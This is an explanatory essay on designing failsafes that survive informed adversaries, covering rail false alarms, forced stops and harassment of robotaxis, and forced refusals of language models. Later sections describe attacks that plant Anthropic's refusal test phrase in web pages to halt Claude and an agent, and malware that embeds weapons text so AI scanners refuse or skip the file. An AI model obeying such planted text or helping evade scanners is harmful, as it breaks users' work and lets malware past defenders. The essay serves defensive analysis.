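# Designing AI failsafes that stay safe when adversaries know how they work

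## What a failsafe is and what an informed adversary can do with it

A failsafe is a behaviour that a system adopts to limit harm when it detects danger, a fault or misuse. A driverless car with a failing sensor pulls over or stops. A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, refuses a request that looks dangerous or hands it to a weaker model. An operator sends a shutdown command to a malfunctioning machine. People who know what triggers a failsafe can trigger it when nothing is wrong.

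Late on 5 April 2026, a false alarm reached the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway. The centre followed its procedure and told four trains to stop, and services resumed 20 minutes later (Taipei Times, 2026). In October prosecutors indicted a university student for allegedly sending the alarm (Focus Taiwan, *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains*, 2026). Forced triggering means setting off a failsafe on purpose when the danger it guards against is absent.

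### The parts of a failsafe

A failsafe has four parts. The trigger is the condition or signal that sets it off. The stop command carries the decision to whatever has to act on it. The fallback state is what the system does afterwards, such as standing still, refusing, or running in a simpler mode. Recovery is the return to normal operation, including the question of who may order it. In Taiwan the alarm signal was the trigger, the centre's instruction to the trains was the stop command, and four stationary trains were the fallback state. Recovery took 20 minutes. As far as the public reports show, the procedure worked as its designers intended, but there was no emergency.

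Software failsafes have the same parts. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a failsafe triggered by a safety classifier. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks what a model reads or writes and can block it. When it intervenes, the answer stops and the developer's program receives a refusal code. The page's instructions for recovery are to retry the request on a different model. Sometimes the second model is the fallback state. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic announcement that certain flagged requests to its model Claude Fable 5 would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", another Anthropic model.

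One part of a failsafe can be sound while another is not. A car with a good trigger but a bad fallback state may correctly detect a fault in its steering and then stop on a level crossing. A refusal may do no harm in itself and still cause trouble if the program around the model cannot resume work.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the check breaks. A system fails closed if it blocks activity whenever a check fails or cannot run, and it fails open if it lets the activity continue. In a power cut, an electrically locked bank vault fails closed, so the money stays protected. An office exit with a magnetic lock fails open, because the magnet releases without current, and people can get out. Neither choice is safe in general, because the right one depends on what the system protects.

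Both choices also help an adversary who can cause the power cut. At the vault, the bank can no longer reach its own money, which is a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable without taking it over. At the office, a thief can walk in. Some designs are closed in one direction and open in the other. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. But the door has to open for everyone inside, so a shoplifter can leave through it even when there is no emergency.

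### Assuming that the enemy knows

The idea that a designer should plan for a fully informed enemy comes from military cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out what an army should require of a cipher. He argued that a few people exchanging letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious scheme, but an army's commanders need a method that will serve for years, and they cannot all change their conventions whenever they like.

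Kerckhoffs listed six requirements. Three are practical: the system must suit the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and work it, and it must be easy to use. Another is that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. He is best known for the other two. The first is that the system must not depend on secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English translation that Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* reprints. The second is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

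Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping the apparatus secret, which included the tables, codebooks and machines but not the key. He objected to relying on this secrecy mainly because a codebook carried by many people could be lost in any engagement involving one of them, rather than because a traitor might reveal it. He concluded that the army should accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. The modern form of the rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

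Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget the clause about replacing the key. Kerckhoffs thought it essential, but he did not think anyone should count on timely key changes in the confusion of a long campaign. Some of his contemporaries argued that a weak cipher would do, since wartime orders matter for only three or four hours and the key can always be changed. He answered that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can read every other message under the same key. As an example of the harm a lost cipher can do, he cited a Spaniard who stole the French commander Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns.

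*Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia article, gives a practical reason to put all the secrecy into the key. A key is small and its owner can replace it, whereas a method in wide use is large, hard to change, and open to anyone who can buy or steal a device and take it apart. The article quotes the security researcher Steve Bellovin, who had heard from a former US National Security Agency official that the official's centre assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Bellovin takes the principle to mean that designers should assume the enemy has a copy, and may then treat secrecy as one more hurdle. How much to publish is still in dispute.

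Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave the assumption an exact form in 1949. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each of which turns any message into a cryptogram. The key is the index i that picks one of them, so a message M becomes the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is, and intercepts E, but does not know i.

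Shannon gave two reasons for assuming that a codebreaker knows which kind of cipher is in use, even though a real one often may not. First, uncertainty about the cipher can be treated as part of the key. If the sender might be using any of three kinds of cipher, the choice among them becomes the first part of the key i. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He compared it to game theory, which assumes that an opponent finds out one's strategy.

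Shannon also mentions a limiting case that matters a good deal for failsafes. If the family contains only one transformation, there is nothing to choose and so no key. The enemy then has the same information as the intended receiver and can recover the message by running the transformation backwards.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought Kerckhoffs's rule into computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page listing them in *Principles*, for students of computer security. Under their principle of open design, a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords and never on attackers' ignorance. They add a benefit that Kerckhoffs had only touched on. When the design is public, many reviewers can examine it without endangering the mechanism, and sceptical users can check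 that it is good enough. They also record a dissent, common among people used to military security, that a secret design makes an attack harder and especially raises the attacker's risk of detection.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a mechanism should refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to shut out someone who should have got in, and that person will complain, so the mistake is soon found. If a mechanism instead allows everything except a list of cases to refuse, a mistake tends to let through something it should have refused, and in normal use nobody may notice.

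Most AI failsafes allow the system to act unless they detect a problem. A car keeps driving unless its software detects a reason to stop, and a chatbot answers unless a classifier fires. This is probably unavoidable, since a car that needed proof of safety before every metre would hardly move. Saltzer and Schroeder could call a mistaken refusal safe because they were protecting stored information, and a user who cannot open a file for an hour has usually lost only that hour. Even so, they noted that experienced users of most systems knew some way to crash them and so deny everyone else access. A mistaken stop can do far more harm when the system is a vehicle in traffic.

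### Why the principle does not carry over directly

Kerckhoffs could do without secrecy in the apparatus because a cipher can keep its secret in the key. Some failsafes can do the same. A key can authenticate an operator's shutdown command, that is, prove that it comes from someone entitled to give it. The designer can then publish everything else, and the operator can replace the key if it leaks. The 1883 rules apply to these failsafes almost word for word, including the warning about how reliably people change keys in practice.

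A car's reaction to a pedestrian cannot depend on a secret. The car must brake for a child who runs after a ball and for a man who steps out to make it brake. It cannot require a password from either, because the people who most need the trigger to work may never have heard of it. In Shannon's terms, the family has only one member, so the honest pedestrian and the hostile one have the same information and the same power over the car.

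The manufacturer might try to keep some detail secret, such as the exact distance at which the car reacts. By Shannon's first reply, that detail would then be part of the key, so it would have to meet Kerckhoffs's requirement that keys be easy to change. But braking distances depend on physics, so no one can change them every month, and anyone can observe them wherever the cars drive.

Language models fall in between. A company can retrain a safety classifier, so it is easier to change than a braking distance. But the classifier has to read text from anybody, and everyone knows roughly what a dangerous request looks like.

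A cipher is designed so that an enemy who knows how it works still can't achieve anything. A failsafe with an open trigger can't meet that standard, because the enemy can always set it off. The designer can still control how much the enemy gains by doing so, which depends on what the fallback state exposes, how long it lasts, and who can end it.

### Four uses of full knowledge

The most direct use is to set off the failsafe deliberately. The adversary wants the interruption itself and needs to know only the trigger. Taiwan's false alarm was one example. Another came in Poland in August 2023, when hackers transmitted a signal that triggered emergency stops on trains in the north-west of the country, as Strzelecki (2023) reported for Reuters in *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network*. In an AI case, Anthropic had published a fixed test phrase that made Claude refuse,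 so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. The phrase was a key in Kerckhoffs's terms, but it was public and users could not change it. The security researcher Nick Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who got the phrase into text that Claude was reading could halt it, and that Anthropic had closed the gap by May 2026.

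An adversary may instead want to prevent the failsafe from firing. A hotel guest does this by covering the smoke detector before lighting a cigarette, and someone else does it by wording a harmful request so that a classifier lets it pass. In both cases the danger is real, and the adversary gets whatever the failsafe would have stopped.

Someone who exploits the fallback state triggers the failsafe mainly for what happens after the interruption. For example, a thief may set off a warehouse's fire alarm because it unlocks the doors. Frichette describes a similar possible consequence in software, though he reports no case of it. Where an AI system polices users' conduct, a user could escape the check by forcing the system to refuse in their own session. This would work if the surrounding program fails open, meaning it treats a refusal as though the check had found nothing. The user would gain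 very little if the program fails closed and suspends the session until a person has reviewed it.

The slowest method is to cause so many false alarms (false positives) that people switch the failsafe off. Suppose an alarm sounds four times a year, twice for real emergencies and twice by accident, so half of its alarms deserve a response. If an adversary adds 96 false alarms, only two in a hundred do, even though the detector works as well as before. Operators who then disconnect it have disabled the failsafe for the adversary, much as a household might take the battery out of a smoke alarm above the toaster.

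Defending against one of these uses can make another easier. A less sensitive trigger is harder to force and produces fewer false alarms, but it also misses more real dangers, which helps an adversary who wants to stay undetected.

Most of what follows concerns forced triggering, exploited fallback states and deliberate false alarms, which have the most public documentation. Attacks that suppress a failsafe are probably less documented partly because they are harder to notice. Everyone aboard notices when a train stops, but when someone keeps a failsafe from firing, the system carries on as usual and there may be nothing to report.

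## How driverless cars are made to stop

A driverless car turns what it senses into movement in three stages. First, software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. Planning software then chooses a manoeuvre, and control software converts it into steering, acceleration and braking. A false sensor reading or an over-cautious planning rule can cause a needless stop.

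*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) divides planning into three layers, as industrial systems typically do. Route planning picks the roads. Behavioural planning makes driving decisions such as whether to keep cruising, change lanes or stop at a crossing. Local planning works out the exact path. At the time, behavioural planners in industry generally ran on hand-written rules, so a single number in one rule could determine whether a car stopped.

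*SafePlanner* (2026), a study of planning software, explains how Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, stops a car. The planner creates a virtual "stop wall" in front of the car instead of setting its speed to zero, and does this for obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs. At a stop sign, the planner can ignore the wall once the car has met the conditions for moving off, but only while the software classes the scene as a stop sign. The researchers found that a change of route at the wrong moment made the software reclassify the scene, and the car, which had stopped correctly, then failed to set off again.

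Other stops begin with the sensors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to make a lidar register an obstacle that did not exist. The test car ran Autoware, another open-source driving system, and travelled at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board. It stopped for the false obstacle. The researchers attributed this to a weakness in the sensing rather than the planning, since the planner had responded sensibly to false information.

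### Why weak evidence is enough

A simple calculation shows why a well-designed car stops so readily. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real. Driving into a real hazard costs C_hit, stopping for nothing costs C_stop, and a correct decision costs nothing. Driving on then has an average cost of p × C_hit, and stopping has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is the cheaper choice whenever

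p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore stop even when it is 99.8% likely that nothing is wrong. The ratio is only illustrative, and hand-written planners use safety margins rather than this formula, but the same imbalance leads their designers to favour stopping. Wan and colleagues suspected that commercial planners err towards caution because one fatal crash can bring lawsuits and halt a whole business.

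Someone who wants to stop the car therefore needs to give it very little evidence of a hazard. Raising the threshold, say to 1%, would do more harm than good. On 1,000 occasions when the probability of a hazard is 0.5%, the car stops every time under the old threshold, 995 times needlessly. Under the new one, it drives on every time and has five collisions. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, those five collisions are about five times as bad as the 995 needless stops. An adversary could also still stop the car by producing more convincing evidence. Somebody standing in the road makes the car almost certain of a hazard, which exceeds any practical threshold.

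Making stops less harmful avoids this trade-off. Suppose better engineering lets the car pull aside and resume quickly, so that the harm of a needless stop falls from 1 to 0.1. If the designers leave the threshold where it was, the car stops as often as before and has no additional collisions, and each forced stop does a tenth of the damage. Strictly applied, the formula now gives a lower threshold of about 0.01%. The car would then stop more often, but the extra stops would do little harm and some of them would prevent collisions.

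A planner can also improve its estimate of p. A box lying beside the road poses little danger to a car that stays in its lane, so a planner that stops for it has overestimated the danger. Correcting that mistake need not cause any collisions, but it is hard to find such mistakes without removing caution that the car needs.

### A search for needless stops

Wan and colleagues built a tool for finding these mistakes, partly in response to a video of a Waymo robotaxi that stayed stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking its way. Remote operators tried twice to help but made matters worse, and a roadside crew had to come. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected that the planner was at fault, although they could not be certain.

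Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software a great many varied inputs in search of a failure. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes in the computing sense, which are easy to recognise. A needless stop is harder to define, because a car that halts behind an obstacle in its lane is behaving correctly. The researchers therefore wrote down conditions, taken from common driving norms, under which a planner ought to carry on. They called these planning invariants. For a car following its lane, the invariant has the form

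(every object x in the scene is harmless) → not Stop.

A stop is a flaw if every object in the scene is harmless. A static object is harmless if it is off the road. A pedestrian is harmless if they are off the road and show no intention of moving into the car's way. Another vehicle is harmless if it is following behind the car or driving somewhere irrelevant to the car's plans.

PlanFuzz then searches for such scenes by imitating evolution. It starts from a recorded scene and adds objects at random. If an object breaks the conditions, for instance by intruding on the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest position that satisfies them. It runs the planner on each scene, keeps those that came closest to causing a stop, and varies and recombines them for the next round.

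The planner outputs only stop or go, which doesn't show how close a run came to stopping the car. PlanFuzz measures this using values inside the planner's code. For example, a rule might stop the car when the free width ahead is less than the car's own width. PlanFuzz can calculate the difference between the two widths on each run and search for inputs that reduce it, long before the decision changes.

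The researchers tested the planners in Apollo 3.0 and Apollo 5.0 and one from Autoware. They gave PlanFuzz 40 simulated drives covering eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking. It found nine previously unreported flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop a car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. The Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, then the latest. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the guidance from inside the code. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine in 24 hours.

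One of the nine cases was probably a programming error. The other eight came from rules that worked as written but were too cautious. Some of these rules set a fixed safety margin around every object, including objects outside the lane. On a narrow street, these margins could take up so much of an empty lane that the software treated it as blocked. Other rules led to wrong predictions about what an object would do, so the car might wait for something parked to take its turn.

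The evidence from real roads is more limited than some accounts imply. A caption in a UC Irvine press release (2022) describes a course where researchers tested "the reactions of driverless cars". According to the paper, the team drove a car by hand for safety, recorded its sensor data and ran Autoware on the recording. The software chose to stop in every frame, which confirms the flaw with real sensor data, but no driverless car halted. The team demonstrated complete stops only in a simulator, and it had no access to the code of commercial robotaxis.

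Wan and colleagues proposed a patch for the programming error. They had no ready fix for the other eight, because a smaller margin might make the car less safe. They suggested varying the margin with speed, since a slow car needs less room, and detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but left both for future work. Detection looks less promising to me than varying the margin, because Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, noted in the press release that a car cannot tell an object left by accident from one left on purpose.

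Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) later studied the opposite failure in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*. They searched for maneuvers by another driver that would look innocent but lead a self-driving system to break safety rules. In simulation they found 219 such attacks against openpilot, an open-source driving system, and 122 against Autoware. In 73.3% of the attacks, the victim hit a vehicle, a pedestrian or a static object. Autoware was too cautious about roadside objects in the earlier study and not cautious enough about other traffic in this one, so making it more or less cautious overall would not have solved both problems.

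Commercial cars also make both kinds of error. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade drove through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 in May 2026 and then sped up. There is no sign that Waymo had made its cars less cautious beforehand.

### People who stop robotaxis on purpose

In 2023 a San Francisco activist group, Safe Street Rebel, began using traffic cones to immobilise robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company that ended its commercial service in the city later that year. Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non Profit* (2023) explains that the cones interfered with the cars' sensors, so the cars stayed where they were. The group objected to companies keeping the profits of the technology while the public bore its costs. The protesters' whole aim was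 to stop the cars, and they needed no technical skill to do it.

Other people have stopped cars to get at the passengers. KQED reported that in September 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car could not leave while they blocked its path. She later told the Washington Post that she had felt "powerless". Three other riders describe frightening journeys in the Post's report, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024). One, Stephanie, was riding home with her sister when a carload of young men followed them. She did not know how to change the car's route, whereas a human driver could have avoided leading the men to her house.

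Around that time, Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* noted that its reporters could find no case of a robotaxi passenger being robbed or violently assaulted. More serious attacks have since come to light. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes a man who tried to open the locked doors of a Waymo in San Francisco and said he wanted to kill the people inside. Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the attacker, he moved off, and the car drove away.

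On 9 May 2026 two men stopped a Waymo in the same city and smashed its windows with a passenger, Sherman Watson, inside. *Incident 1599* in the AI Incident Database reports that remote support declined Watson's request to move the car and that he later said he had feared for his life. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn.

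These attacks expose a gap in the stopping rule, which counts no harm from a stop when the hazard is real. That hardly matters when a stop delays the passenger by half a minute, but during an attack, standing still exposes the passenger to harm even though the person in front of the car is real. The sensible comparison is then between C_stop and p × C_hit. If somebody is certainly in the way, p is 1, and the car should wait unless waiting would do more harm than hitting that person. A frightened human driver might make that judgement in a second. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that robotaxi passengers have no way to order a car to break the rules of the road, for instance by driving at someone in self-defence. If they could, a passenger who wanted to hurt a pedestrian could give the same order.

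Public accounts show little change in how Waymo handles these situations. In 2024 the company called them "extremely rare" and advised passengers who felt threatened to call 911. Its spokesman said that support agents stayed on the line and worked with the police. He also said that passengers could tell the car to pull over or change its destination, but that staff could not alter its specific route. In the attack on Watson two years later, the car still stayed put and support staff would not move it. Barmann writes that the company "hasn't much addressed this safety issue".

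The most persistent known case is in Denver, where Waymo opened its service in September 2026. One man is believed to have attacked its cars about 30 times, blocking them with his Toyota and traffic cones and pelting them with eggs (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). The cones work because the cars treat the areas they mark as off limits (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The man's motive is unknown. Waymo had to take the cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning.

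### Pedestrians and the game of chicken

In an article published online in 2016 and in a journal issue in 2018, Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted a milder and much more widespread form of this behaviour. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), his summary of the argument, compares a pedestrian and a car at a crossing to players in a game of chicken. In that game, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A player who will certainly not swerve has the advantage, because the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

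A pedestrian usually gives way to a human driver, even with the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting for the car to pass, the pedestrian should step out only when the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million, and few people would trust a stranger that far. A driverless car doesn't get drunk or distracted, it obeys the law, and everyone knows this. The pedestrian can safely cross in front of it if it has enough room to brake. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver in his model with a self-driving car, the pedestrian went from losing to winning, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*.

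He expected that in cities where such cars dominate, people would cross wherever they liked, cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane, and driverless cars would become so slow in dense centres that some travellers would walk or cycle instead. Driverless cars might also cut in front of one another, each relying on the other to brake. City governments could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could accept the change and give the streets over to pedestrians.

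The argument depends on people being able to recognise a driverless car, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out and Millard-Ball acknowledged. While human drivers share the road, a pedestrian who cannot tell the difference has to assume that a car might not stop. Wan and colleagues cite a 2016 news report that Volvo would leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers would not bully them. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise because their sensors are conspicuous.

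There is evidence that people exploit driverless cars' caution. When the Post's reporter rode through Golden Gate Park in one, laughing cyclists held it up by weaving in front of it. Waymo had earlier found that its cars struggled to pull away from stop signs because human drivers took advantage of their caution. But in most of the documented cases, people wanted to annoy, protest or intimidate, whereas the pedestrian Millard-Ball describes only wants to cross the road sooner.

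His prediction about whole cities has much less support. Stumpf says Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and the known cases of deliberate blocking are few by comparison. That does not refute him, because he was imagining the year 2050 and because the news will rarely report a pedestrian making a robotaxi brake for two seconds. A proper test would compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars on the same streets. Crowds can also immobilise the cars without meaning to. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie complained that Waymos had struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and ended up blocking key streets.

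### Countermeasures

The natural defence against phantom obstacles is a second, independent sensor that an adversary would also have to fool. Its benefit is limited because the stopping threshold is so low. Suppose a lidar reading indicates a 50% chance that something is in the road, but a camera with a clear view detects nothing. If the camera misses one real obstacle in 100 and never reports one that isn't there, the probability of an obstacle drops to about 1%. That is still ten times the threshold of 0.1%, so the car should stop. To justify driving on, the camera would have to miss fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. A rule that the car stops only when both sensors detect an obstacle would implicitly raise the threshold.

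A graded response avoids some of this difficulty. The car can slow down at the first doubtful reading and stop only if the doubt persists. Slowing down has few drawbacks, makes any collision less severe, and gives the sensors time to take more readings. Whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it stands. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which robotaxis blocked traffic, buses and emergency vehicles, and suggests remedies such as smoother motion planning and pulling over to a safe place before stopping. The incidents were not attacks, but the remedies would also reduce what an adversary gains by forcing a car to stop.

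Neither measure helps when someone stands in front of a car, because the sensors have correctly detected a person and the car has to wait. Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, studied this behaviour before robotaxis were common. They hid the driver of a car so that it seemed to drive itself, and recorded reactions on public roads that ranged from playful to aggressive. They called the behaviour griefing, an online gaming term for harassing other players. They also proposed design principles for dealing with it, which they described as speculative and meant to stimulate discussion. They cite a 2019 patent application for a system that detects when people are bullying a self-driving car.

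Detection would be useful mainly if it brought help sooner. A passenger usually has to call support or the police, which is difficult during an attack. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Post that a solution would need better planning and sensing in the car, as well as coordination with remote staff.

The cars' cameras have not deterred attackers as consistently as they should. In 2025 San Francisco police arrested a man over four incidents of vandalism against Waymos, and prosecutors charged him with a felony. In Denver the police have photographs and video of the egg-thrower, but a spokesman for the district attorney said no crime seemed to have occurred because there was no damage. The district attorney's office is still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to make him stop. Passengers have had trouble getting the recordings. Waymo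 refused to give Stephanie footage that might have shown her pursuers' number plate, or to give Watson footage of the attack on the car he was riding in. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for Watson's footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

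## How language models are made to refuse

A language model may refuse because its training leads it to write a refusal, or because a safety classifier cuts off the response. Text the user didn't write, such as a sentence on a web page the model has opened, can trigger either one. Anyone who controls that text may be able to stop the model, much as a person standing in the road can stop a robotaxi.

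### Where a refusal comes from

A newly built model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its responses. If the example answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, or if the raters prefer one, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics, so its response depends on all the text it receives and is hard to predict exactly.

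A safety classifier decides whether content is safe, independently of what the model would have done. Llama Guard, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, and these classifiers can block a response before it begins or partway through.

The refusal code described in Anthropic's developer guide marks only a classifier's decision. When the model itself refuses, the program calling it receives ordinary text, so a program that checks only for the code will treat the model's "I can't help with that" as an answer.

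When a chatbot searches the web or opens a file, the surrounding program adds the results to the text the model reads. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that the model reads its instructions and the file as one continuous text, and cannot reliably tell where one ends and the other begins.

Classifiers also have to read text added to the conversation from other sources, because people could otherwise hide dangerous requests in files. The checks on the Fable models cover stored memories, connected services, search results and files. Anthropic tells users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type". The company calls these safeguards "intentionally broad" and says it is working to reduce false positives.

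Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) formalize the problem in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. Let f be a classifier that returns 1 for an unsafe request and 0 for a safe one. The classifier receives a user's harmless text u joined to some other text t, and normally f(u + t) = 0. If an adversary can replace t with t′ so that f(u + t′) = 1, the user gets a refusal even though u has not changed. Ideally, the adversary wants a t′ that does this for every harmless u.

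### Anthropic's test phrase

Anthropic published a test phrase that made Claude refuse, so developers could check how their programs handled refusals. They needed to check because Claude can send its answer to a program piece by piece, and a classifier may stop it after the user has seen part of it. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation warned that the refusal code came without an explanation, so developers had to write their own message to the user, deal with the unfinished answer and clean up the conversation.

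The phrase gave them the same result every time. Without it, they could have tested all this only by writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules and hoping the classifier caught it.

It did the same for everyone else. Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original research on this use of the phrase. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added the phrase to every page of a personal website. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. A reader complained that publicising the trick would lead someone to build a tool against it. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep the trick secret should urge Anthropic to remove the phrase from its documentation.

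Aphyr used the phrase to keep a machine away from a personal site, but others used it to sabotage someone else's software. In March 2026 somebody posted it on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself. *The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom, gives the agent's own account. The comment posted with the phrase read "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". Whenever the agent's scheduled task fetched the page, the session ended without an error message.

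Finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs recorded usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. The first attempted fix, removing the agent's Wikipedia task, did not help, probably because the phrase was already in the text saved from earlier runs.

Refusals persist in this way because a model does not remember earlier messages by itself, so the chat program sends it the whole conversation again at each turn. If the phrase arrives in the third message, it is still there when the user asks something harmless in the fourth, and the classifier blocks that request too. Anthropic's documentation told developers to remove or change the refused message before continuing, and warned that the refusals would otherwise go on.

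The phrase could do more damage in an automated review. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers a system that gives a model a design document or source code and lets the model choose which checks to run. If the document contains the phrase, the model stops before choosing any checks. The record of the run may then look like a normal completion, so the document appears to have been reviewed when it wasn't.

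Some developers protected their own software by deleting the phrase from incoming text. Clawdbot, an open-source assistant, used such a filter to keep the phrase out of saved conversations, according to a session log on Traces. By mid-May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer listed the phrase. Removing it there would have achieved little without the patch that Frichette reports, because people had already copied the phrase to many other places.

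Anthropic could have made the phrase safer from the start by having it not work in web pages that Claude reads. Developers who want to test refusals control the request, so they can put the phrase there themselves. One of Aphyr's readers predicted that Anthropic would add this restriction. Anthropic could also have given each developer a private phrase and a way to replace it, as Kerckhoffs required of keys.

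### The Hades malware

A fixed phrase is easy to filter out, but text that causes a refusal through its meaning is harder to filter because an adversary can keep rewording it.

In June 2026 researchers at the security company Socket found such text in malware called Hades, which was spreading through PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download code packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports 37 malicious package files in a first wave and 23 in a second. Some were tampered-with versions of real bioinformatics tools, and others imitated popular packages. Hades stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers and from the automated systems that build software.

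The program's developers had added weapons-related text that did not affect how it ran. According to SC Media, Socket's researchers thought the text was probably meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse the file.

Socket concluded that the vulnerable scanners were those that gave a file to a language model without clearly marking its contents as untrusted. Such a scanner might refuse, become confused, or reach a verdict before it got to the malicious code. Older methods still worked, including rules that match known malicious patterns, measurements of randomness that reveal scrambled data, analysis of the code's structure, and monitoring of what a program does when it runs. None of these methods depends on whether a topic is forbidden, so the added text does not stop them.

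There is little evidence of how often the trick succeeded. A public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2026-5324*, says the text causes scanners to skip the file entirely, while Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* says only that the text might stop cursory checks. Socket's report doesn't name any scanner that the text defeated. Socket's AI scanner flagged one of the packages, but that package lacked the file containing the text, so the detection isn't evidence of whether the trick works.

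JFrog notes that malware authors who target AI scanners usually want a verdict that the file is clean rather than a refusal. The security firm StepSecurity found a prompt of this kind in the same broader campaign, according to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET. To get a false verdict, the attacker has to make the model obey an instruction hidden in the file, which developers train models to resist. A refusal is easier to cause because the model only has to behave as it was trained to. But a refusal helps the attacker only if the scanning system then lets the file through.

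WeLiveSecurity also describes a later case, GuardBreaker, in which a comment in the code interfered with AI-assisted analysis. The security vendor Security Arsenal attributes it to UAC-0099, a group that was attacking Ukrainian targets. The vendor warns that a security team's software may log such a sample as a routine refusal, and analysts may then give it low priority or never see an AI assessment of it.

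### Experiments with forced refusals

Researchers had measured forced refusals two years before Hades, beginning with systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the documents most similar to the question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Companies use it to answer questions from customer reviews, internal reports or web pages. Outsiders can write or edit documents in many of these collections.

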